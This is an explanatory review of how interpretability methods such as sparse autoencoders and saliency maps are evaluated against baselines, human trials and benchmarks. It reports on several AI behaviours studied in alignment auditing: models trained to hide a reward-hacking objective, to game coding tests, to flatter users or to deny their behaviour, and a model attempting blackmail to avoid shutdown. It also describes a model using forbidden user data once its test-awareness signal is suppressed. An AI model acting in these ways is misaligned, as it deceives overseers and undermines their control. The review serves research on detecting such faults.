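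Marks also distinguished two conclusions that people might draw when a simple baseline does well. One is that an earlier SAE success was less impressive than it seemed, because the task was easy. The other is that fewer problems require interpretability. He thought that good results from a linear probe used only as a classifier should lead to the second conclusion, because people never look at what the probe has learned.

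Marks gave an example from his own work. His group had used SAE latents to remove a gender cue from a classifier that reads short biographies, without any labelled examples of gender. Others later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but he still thought interpretability had an advantage on the general problem of controlling what a model relies on without data that isolate it.

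A member of the DeepMind team replied that this experiment was only one of the reasons they had changed their minds. Several attempts at useful tasks had failed, SAEs had shown many other defects, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. The team member added that it would have been acceptable for the SAE probes to perform slightly worse, but a large gap implied that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

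Another commenter suggested that the model may have a concept similar to harmful intent that doesn't match the benchmark's definition. An SAE that correctly identified this concept would then lose to a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, instead of a label chosen by people. This would be a fairer test of whether SAEs reveal how a model works. But a company that wants to block harmful requests needs to apply the benchmark's definition, and the linear probe does that better.

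### Choosing better latents for steering

Some researchers responded that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguished latents that respond to certain words in the input from latents that make the model produce certain words. A latent rarely does both. For example, one that was active on the word "primary" had almost no useful effect on the output, and when they turned it up very high, the model just repeated "school".

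To find latents of the second kind, they amplified each latent once on a neutral opening such as "In my experience," and measured how much more likely its associated words became. They dropped latents that scored below a threshold. On the larger Gemma model, the SAE steering score rose from AxBench's 0.191 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.140 to 0.470 at the other. They described this as a two- to threefold improvement that made SAEs competitive with methods that need labelled data.

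Selection accounts for only part of the improvement. When Arad and colleagues repeated the AxBench test without dropping any latents, they already got 0.293 and 0.387 at the two layers, perhaps because they used different instructions and a different language model as judge. Most of the improvement at the second layer therefore came before any selection. They also took the other methods' scores from AxBench, which averages over all the concepts, while the improved SAE scores cover only the concepts whose latents passed the threshold. The selection doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards one of the dropped concepts. Even with these advantages, the SAE latents scored about half as well as prompting, which scored 1.075 and 1.072.

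In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions of latents with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer websites. They matched each latent to the tag whose posts it picked out best and kept the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, these latents scored about as high on steering as LoRA did in AxBench, but still lower than prompting.

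The tags were probably easier concepts than those in AxBench, since prompting also did better on them. More importantly, Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents and looked for concepts that suited them, while a user normally starts with a concept. They showed that some latents steer well and that people had underrated them because of poor labels, but they didn't show that an SAE will contain a good latent for any concept a user chooses. They described steering with latents as a kind of controlled damage to the model, more useful in research than in a product.

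The two replies also disagree about the cause. Arad and colleagues credited their test of a latent's effect on the output, but Jørgensen and Hansen found that the same test added little once the labels were good. The question was still open in August 2026. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reported that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach, and suggested also including similar latents, since training can split one concept across several. For unlearning, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also disputes the earlier negative verdict.

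### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues (2025) offered a different defence in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They accepted the negative results but limited them to tasks such as detection and steering, where the researcher names the concept at the start. They argued that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts the researcher hasn't named, such as an unexpected feature of a text that biases a model's output, or patterns in medical data that predict a patient's health. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so nobody can train one for a concept they haven't thought of.

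This fits what happened in the DeepMind experiment, where the team thought of question marks only after looking at the latents. It also explains why the same people could find SAEs both disappointing and useful. But SAEs should be compared with simpler methods for discovery too. Kantamneni's team found the faults in their datasets by checking which texts most strongly activated a linear probe trained for another purpose. In the exchange with Marks, one participant compared SAEs to clustering and other general tools for exploring data, and thought it unclear whether using SAEs leads to better hypotheses than using methods that don't rely on the model's internals.

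### Weak baselines elsewhere in machine learning

Researchers have measured how common the same problem is in other parts of machine learning. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 neural-network methods from leading conferences for recommending products or films. With reasonable effort, they could reproduce only seven. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. The failure rate among the 18 could be anywhere from 33% (6/18), if all 11 methods they could not reproduce were sound, to 94% (17/18), if none were.

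*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Papers in this area had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of much older methods. When the researchers ran old and new methods under the same conditions, the improvements were marginal at best. Some papers had given the new method a stronger network than the old one, and many had used the test set to decide when to stop training.

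*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews attempts to solve the equations of fluid flow faster with machine learning. Of 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) had compared their method with a weak baseline. Some of these claims may still be true, since a method that beats a weak baseline might also beat a strong one, but readers can't tell from such a comparison.

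McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers often leave negative results unpublished or report only the outcomes that favour their method. This makes it hard to judge a method by counting the papers in its favour. If Kantamneni's team had stopped when the SAE win rate reached 19.6%, they could have published an encouraging paper with correct numbers.

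## Trying the method on the job it was sold for

Developers offered saliency maps and SAEs to help people such as a doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis or an auditor looking for a hidden goal. The probing and steering experiments scored the method's output, and no doctor or auditor took part. A trial in use measures the benefit by comparing how well some people do a job with the method and how well others do the same job without it. The two kinds of test can give different results, because a map can mark the right pixels without changing anyone's decision. People can also like an explanation that doesn't help them.

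### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers to new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this standard to test five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates. One classifier labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations were for text and tables rather than images, but one of them, LIME, resembles a saliency map. It fits a weighted sum to the model's answers on variations of an input and shows the weights.

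In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then reviewed the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In another test, they predicted the model's answer to an edited version of an input, first without and then with an explanation of its original answer. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by working out the correct answer themselves.

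Without explanations, participants correctly predicted about 63% of the model's answers on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points. Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by almost 10 points. No method clearly helped with reviews. Hase and Bansal's two main tables contain 20 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so these two successes are tentative. The margins of error were around ten points either way, so the study could also have missed a modest benefit.

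The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Their ratings did not predict whether they would answer correctly, so asking people if an explanation is helpful is a poor substitute for testing whether it helps. An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated, but it raised accuracy on incomes by only 0.3 points.

There is less evidence on saliency maps for this job. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) gave maps to people familiar with machine learning and asked them to choose between models and predict how models would respond to changed inputs. The maps produced no detectable improvement, though the sample was too small to rule out a very slight one.

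### Spotting a false cue

Saliency maps seem better suited to detecting whether a model relies on something irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, built a model with this fault by placing every bird in its training photographs against a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network gave 97% of backgrounds the label of the matching animal, even with no animal in them. Its saliency maps did put weight on the background.

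They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw images, predictions and one of three kinds of map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but their ratings of the flawed model varied widely and some still recommended it. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels much more firmly, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they mostly relied on its predictions, which they could have judged without a map.

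*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) repeated the wrong-labels task with a neural network in place of the human testers. The network could detect the fault from the predictions alone. With saliency maps, it was right 50–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that the maps contained little information about the fault, so more careful testers would not have done much better with them.

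People who debug a real model usually don't know which false cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, therefore warned only some of their 200 participants that the model might rely on one. They also included a control group that saw only predictions. The median recommendations, again from 1 to 5, were:

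| Shown with the predictions | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of concepts named in advance (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the flawed model, and that only TCAV led warned ones to do so. The medians are slightly more favorable to saliency maps. Unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, a point lower than the control group's, and rated the sound model just as highly as the control group did. The difference for the flawed model was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so many of these participants would probably not have stopped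 a release.

The same researchers measured how often maps raise false alarms. They trained one network on hand X-rays in which a hospital tag revealed the answer, and another that ignored the tag. They compared each network's maps with an ideal map highlighting only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to zero for unrelated images. Guided Backprop scored 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.61 for the one that ignored it. Plain gradients scored 0.65 and 0.56. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network is using it. When the false cue was a blurred background, none of the maps showed it reliably, even to someone who knew what to look for.

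*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may reveal false cues unknown to the user. Its evidence is a score for comparing explanations. The score can show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that people will act on it. The testers in 2020 were still undecided even though their maps highlighted the background.

Maps can help confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible cue. Adebayo and colleagues advise users to compute maps for images that contain the cue, and for the class it is supposed to indicate. Explanations have exposed false cues before. In a well-known example from 2016, researchers used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

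### Reading medical images

The developers of integrated gradients intended it for doctors, among others. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a 2022 study led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta. The study compared how well seven saliency methods and radiologists located signs of ten conditions on chest X-rays. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same images to show how closely experts agree.

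The main score was the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover. Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 50 pixels score 50/150 = 0.33. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the saliency methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24% lower than the second group of radiologists'. On a more lenient test, which only required the most important point to fall inside the reference outline, it did 29% worse. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. But it beat the radiologists on overlap for two conditions, including consolidation, where its score was more than twice theirs.

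Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular shapes, probably because its map has only 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is roughly 140 pixels wide. The classifier may also have used the wrong part of the image. It detected support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time. As Sundararajan and colleagues had warned, such a result doesn't show whether the map or the network was at fault.

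Locating a lesion is closer to a doctor's job than drawing boxes around dogs, but the study did not measure whether maps change diagnoses. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* measured this by having three radiologists assess 912 images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read the images about 25% faster. These are large improvements, but the radiologists had already seen each scan by the time they got the maps, and a second look might have made them faster and more accurate anyway. Randomising the order, or having some radiologists read the scans twice without maps, would have settled this.

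### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The team read these, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, had tested their method on people.

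The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of test, and the team read none of the roughly 18,000 other papers. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, where one in five papers evaluated explanations with users. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%.

The tests that did take place were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Others only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad explanation. Hase and Bansal's result on ratings suggests that researchers learn little about a method's usefulness by asking people whether they find it explainable.

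### Searching for a hidden objective

For SAEs, the comparable job is auditing, or searching a model for harmful tendencies that nobody has identified. In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues set up an auditing game. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams looked for the objective without being told what it was, and three found it.

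The game showed that auditors can find a concealed objective, but it is weak evidence for any particular tool. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The number of winning teams also doesn't show whether they would have won without SAEs, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

AI agents can play the auditing game repeatedly, because each run starts without any memory of the last. In July 2025 *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools also uncovered the hidden goal. In one example, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the model's behaviour.

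In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used agents to compare tools on a larger scale. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one hidden behaviour each, from a set of 14 that included flattering users and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained in each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

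The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, had the target continue them as plain text, and gave the results to the agent. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. None of the three tools used the target's internals. SAEs provided little benefit for any of the four kinds of target.

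SAEs did help with one model, which was trained to criticise proposed AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. If SAEs made no difference, a gap this large in their favour would arise in about one comparison in 130, so one such gap among 56 models is not very surprising. The agent's record of its work is better evidence that SAEs helped, because it shows that active latents for AI governance and regulation led the agent to ask about AI policy. With each of three other tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

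Sometimes the SAE gave the agents a useful clue that they did not follow up. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its active latents included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap. They had developed the SAE tool using quick checks of whether its output was informative, but informative output was not enough for the agents to succeed.

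These results apply to one way of using SAEs. The tool collected latents from 50 general prompts and filtered out those that looked incoherent. A stronger investigator might learn more from them. The hidden behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that develops over a model's whole training.

### Auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release

Anthropic also used SAE latents to study Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before releasing it. Many of the company's safety tests are honeypots, invented situations designed to elicit misbehaviour. The model behaved well in them but often wrote that it was being tested, so Anthropic needed to know whether the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

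Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that a latent labelled "fake or suspicious content" became more active on honeypots over the course of training. When the researchers suppressed this latent and other internal signs of test awareness, the model became more likely to behave unethically. In one scenario, the model had to improve a content filter and had access to user data marked "do not use". It normally refused to use the data, but with the latent suppressed, it did so and acknowledged that this broke the rules. However, none of these interventions made it behave worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

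Anthropic then checked whether the latents could explain differences in behaviour when nobody interfered with them. The researchers ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 honeypots. In runs where it did not mention being tested, the latents predicted good or bad behaviour only slightly better than chance. The latents therefore seem to affect behaviour, but they account for only a small part of why it varies.

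This is probably the best example of SAEs contributing to a decision that mattered, but it is less clear that the work required them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave most of the credit to a simpler technique, which subtracts the activations for a prompt about talking to a real user from those for a prompt about being tested. Someone has to think of test awareness before using this technique, but the model had already been mentioning tests in its answers. The SAE's more distinctive contribution was to show that the latent had become more active during training.

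Anthropic recommended making such audits a standard part of safety testing, and it still uses SAEs in them. But choosing the right latent is difficult. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes tests of several latents related to desperation, in a scenario where a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Amplifying one made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail. Amplifying the others did not, although some looked very similar to it by the usual descriptions.

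The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 rank similar-looking latents by how likely they were to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 using the usual descriptions. The score improved to 0.355 when the descriptions were supplemented with information about which later latents each one affects. The experiment covered only ten groups of latents, selected because they looked alike, but it suggests that auditors should test a latent's effect before relying on its label.

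The volume of output is another problem. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. The researchers tried training an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. An AI judge preferred its descriptions 77% of the time, but when the judge used them to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for a normal SAE. These scores don't measure whether the new version helps auditors find more problems.

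### Why discovery is harder to score than detection

Like Peng and colleagues, Nanda's team concluded that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simpler methods on known concepts. The second claim is much easier to test, because researchers can score a detector on labelled examples. When they explore a model, they have no list of everything there is to find, so they can't calculate what share a tool found.

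A collection of successful discoveries doesn't solve this problem, because it leaves out the time people spent on false leads. In AuditBench, for example, one tool steered the target model towards honesty, but this often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have. Agents with this tool investigated the false confessions, and their success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Researchers can measure how often an agent finds a model's fault if they planted the fault themselves, but the result depends on how they planted it. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by nearly four percentage points. Nobody knows which of these models is most like a future AI system with a fault that nobody planted.

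It is also hard to tell how much the tool contributes. To find a fault, an investigator must get a relevant clue, notice it, turn it into the right hypothesis and confirm it. If the chances of the four steps are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the search succeeds 14% of the time, even though the tool provides a good clue in four cases out of five. A more capable investigator could double the success rate without any change to the SAE. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the way a tool is presented may matter less as agents improve.

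## Checking whether the benchmark measures what matters

Trials with people or AI agents are slow, so researchers who want to improve a method usually rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that produces scores within hours. The scores are proxies for usefulness. Once people compete to raise them, the scores can keep rising after the method has stopped becoming more useful, so the method still seems to be improving.

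### The trade-off that kept improving

SAE designers mostly competed on the trade-off between how accurately an SAE reconstructs its input and how many latents are active. In a post announcing a new benchmark, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues listed nine recent designs and observed that most such work checked little else.

An SAE can improve on this trade-off while becoming less useful. Suppose an SAE has one latent for mammals and one for pigs, and a tenth of the passages about mammals are about pigs. The mammal latent is active on all of these passages and the pig latent on a tenth of them, so an average of 1.1 latents are active per passage. In a second SAE, the pig latent's direction includes the mammal direction, and the mammal latent stays off for pigs. The copy is just as accurate, but the average falls to 1.0. The second SAE therefore scores better on the usual measure, but anyone who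 uses its mammal latent to find passages about mammals will miss a tenth of them. This is called feature absorption, and a penalty on active latents encourages it.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applied eight kinds of measurement to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. With fewer than 100 active latents, the BatchTopK design reconstructed the model's activations most accurately, and Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, came fifth. But in the range of sparsity that people normally use, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measurements. Enlarging the dictionary generally improved reconstruction but made most designs worse at keeping concepts separate.

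The trade-off was somewhat informative, because the original SAE design made the worst copies and other designs also beat it on most other measurements. But Kantamneni and colleagues, using SAEs from the same collection, found that the newer designs were not significantly better at probing.

### Testing the tests

SAEBench soon became the standard way to compare SAEs. In May 2026 one of its developers, David Chanin, published an audit of it. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, proposed that a good metric should have five properties:

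- It gives higher scores to better SAEs when researchers know which ones are better.
- It rises as an SAE trains.
- It gives nearly the same score when someone tests the same SAE again with a different random seed.
- It separates SAEs by much more than its own random variation.
- It ranks SAEs the same way when someone changes a setting that shouldn't matter.

Two metrics did especially badly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a dataset in which all the doctors are men. The researcher switches off the N latents most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the accuracy lost to the bias comes back. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a separate probe for each of several professions. The researcher switches off the N latents that matter most to one probe and measures how much more that probe's accuracy drops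 than the other probes' does on average. A high score on either metric should mean that the SAE keeps concepts in separate latents.

Chanin began by running each test five times on one unchanged SAE from Gemma Scope, so any difference between the runs was noise. If a score has standard deviation s, the difference between two SAEs' scores has standard deviation √2 × s. Chanin had estimated s from only five runs, so the usual 95% cutoff of 1.96 standard deviations rises to 2.776:

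smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 × s

For TPP with 50 latents switched off, s was 0.021, so the smallest reliable difference is about 0.083. The SAE's average score was 0.094, so a rival would have to score almost twice as high before one run of each could show that it was better.

| Metric | Average score | s | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
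| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Many published improvements are smaller than this. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce absorption by replacing random words in the SAE's training text with an ellipsis. The gains they highlighted include a rise in TPP from 0.102 to 0.124, which is about a quarter of the smallest reliable difference at N = 50, and a rise of 0.043 in SCR, which would be reliable at N = 10 but not at N = 500. They did not report which N they used or give error bars. Their method won nine of its 16 comparisons on the two metrics, about what chance would produce, although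 its largest gain, 0.118 on SCR, exceeds every threshold in the table.

These thresholds are only a guide, since the noise varies up to about twofold between SAEs. Averaging repeated test runs lowers them. With five test runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula gives a multiplier of about 1.46 (the paper's text gives 1.0, which doesn't match the formula), so the TPP threshold falls to 0.031, still above the gain of 0.023. Repeating the test reduces only the noise from testing. Training the same design twice produces two different SAEs, so a claim about a design also needs several training runs.

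### Scores that fell during training

Chanin next trained four SAEs of two designs and scored each at 28 points during training. With 50 or more latents switched off, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on for all four SAEs, so someone relying on these scores would stop training almost immediately. SCR fell for two of them even at its standard setting of N = 10.

A falling score is a reason to doubt the metric, but it doesn't prove that the metric is wrong. Training rewards sparse, accurate reconstructions, and in absorption that reward makes a latent less useful, so the metrics might have been detecting real harm. To find out, Chanin needed SAEs whose quality was known.

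*SynthSAEBench* (2026), which Chanin co-wrote, provides artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. Some of the directions form trees, so a narrow concept can be active only when a broader one is. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and measured how closely each one's latents matched the true directions. A good metric should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as this measurement does, with a rank correlation near 1.

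Probing with 16 latents did fairly well, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 on concepts that the SAEs were large enough to represent. TPP had a correlation of −0.03 at N = 10. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, where better SAEs tended to score lower. Even at N = 10, a perfect SAE built from the true directions had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The fall in SCR during training at large N was therefore probably caused by a flaw in the metric. The evidence against TPP at N = 500 is less clear, because TPP correlated at 0.60 with the match to the true directions but at −0.49 with a measure of whether latents were active at the right times.

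The artificial data also support part of what Karvonen's team concluded. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the known directions best even though they reconstructed their inputs poorly, so the finding that reconstruction accuracy can be a poor guide to an SAE's quality doesn't depend on SCR or TPP.

### Telling close variants apart

Most progress on SAEs comes from small changes to an existing design. To see whether SAEBench could detect such changes, Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, three times each. Chanin then estimated how much of the variation in each score came from the setting, from luck in training, and from fluctuation between checkpoints. In simulations with pure noise, the setting's share exceeded 20% in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

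Only seven of 34 metrics passed that mark. Four just measure how accurate the copy is or how many latents are in use. The other three are two versions of probing on 113 datasets and a score for editing one fact without disturbing others. With SCR at N = 10, each of the three training rounds produced a different winner, although this would happen 38% of the time by chance.

Copying accuracy was by far the most precise measurement. Designers probably competed on it for so long partly because it showed small improvements that noise would have hidden in every other metric. But it measured the wrong thing, so its precision only made it easier for them to pursue the wrong goal.

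The most reliable of the other metrics was the probing test with 113 datasets. Chanin attributed its reliability to the number of datasets and more careful probe tuning. But an SAE can score highest on this test and still be oversold, for two reasons. First, the score stayed at 0.881 when Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions among the latents, which makes an SAE useless for copying or steering. Second, the datasets come from Kantamneni's study, in which linear probes on the raw activations generally did at least as well as SAE probes.

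### Can noisy scores guide large choices?

The audit partly supports the objection that choosing between very different designs doesn't require precise scores. The metrics' rankings of four SAEs of two designs agreed moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44, while their rankings of four close variants barely agreed, with an average of 0.08. Even SCR and TPP fell to about zero when Chanin shuffled the decoder, so they can detect a badly broken SAE.

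I would not put much weight on 0.44, though, since it comes from four SAEs that Chanin trained once each.

Metrics can agree with each other and all be wrong. The most important choice, whether to use an SAE at all, requires comparing SAEs with other methods. Karvonen and colleagues noted that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks. They kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover diverse criteria.

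Chanin advised researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, but both remain in use. *Aligned Training* (2026), from the same month as the audit, warns that copying accuracy is only a proxy, then relies on SCR to show that its SAEs are useful. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still reported both metrics in November.

### Similar scores, different latents

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues asked how much data an SAE needs. They trained SAEs of four designs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On most SAEBench metrics, the SAEs trained on less data scored close to the reference. For example, one Gemma SAE scored 0.703 on automatic interpretability with 5 million tokens and 0.712 with 500 million, a gap smaller than Chanin's threshold of 0.016.

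They then paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the reference SAE. A pair counted as the same latent only if that counterpart was the closest match by both encoder and decoder, each with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For a BatchTopK SAE, 2% of latents passed with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. In one loosely matched pair, the small SAE's latent responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

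The amount of data may not be the whole explanation. As Chanin notes, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose had found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds share only about 30% of their latents. Whatever the cause, SAEs with the same good score may contain different latents. As with the randomised controls, this matters more for claims about what a model contains than for a detector that only has to work.

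### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

A benchmark can also be precise and repeatable but measure something other than what its name suggests. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, using the weights that captured the most variation between models (71%). They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

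| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions for research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
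| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capability. A company could raise its score on these just by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. A safety method tested on these benchmarks therefore has to beat a simple baseline, a larger model without the method.

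The way a score is calculated can be enough to make it reward accuracy as well as the property it is meant to measure. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. Suppose one model is 90% confident in its answers and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and the second has 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Across language models, Ren's team found a correlation of 0.955 between accuracy and performance on the Brier score. The correlation was 0.20 for a measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy.

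A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark invalid, since more capable models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that larger models won't solve anyway. GPQA is also a weak example, because researchers who study AI supervision care about how much the supervision helps, not the raw score.

Researchers can often avoid the problem by testing the same model with and without a safety method. Ren and colleagues argue that people tend to drop such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for its ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions correlate with capability at 0.77, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety result.

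A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good either, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. But low correlations show that some safety problems need separate work. Among image classifiers trained to resist attacks, ordinary accuracy had a correlation of −0.42 with accuracy under a gradient-based attack, the kind of result that RobustBench ranks. For ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of difficult photographs, the correlation was 0.98.

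### How often benchmark developers check

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often relied on contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness".

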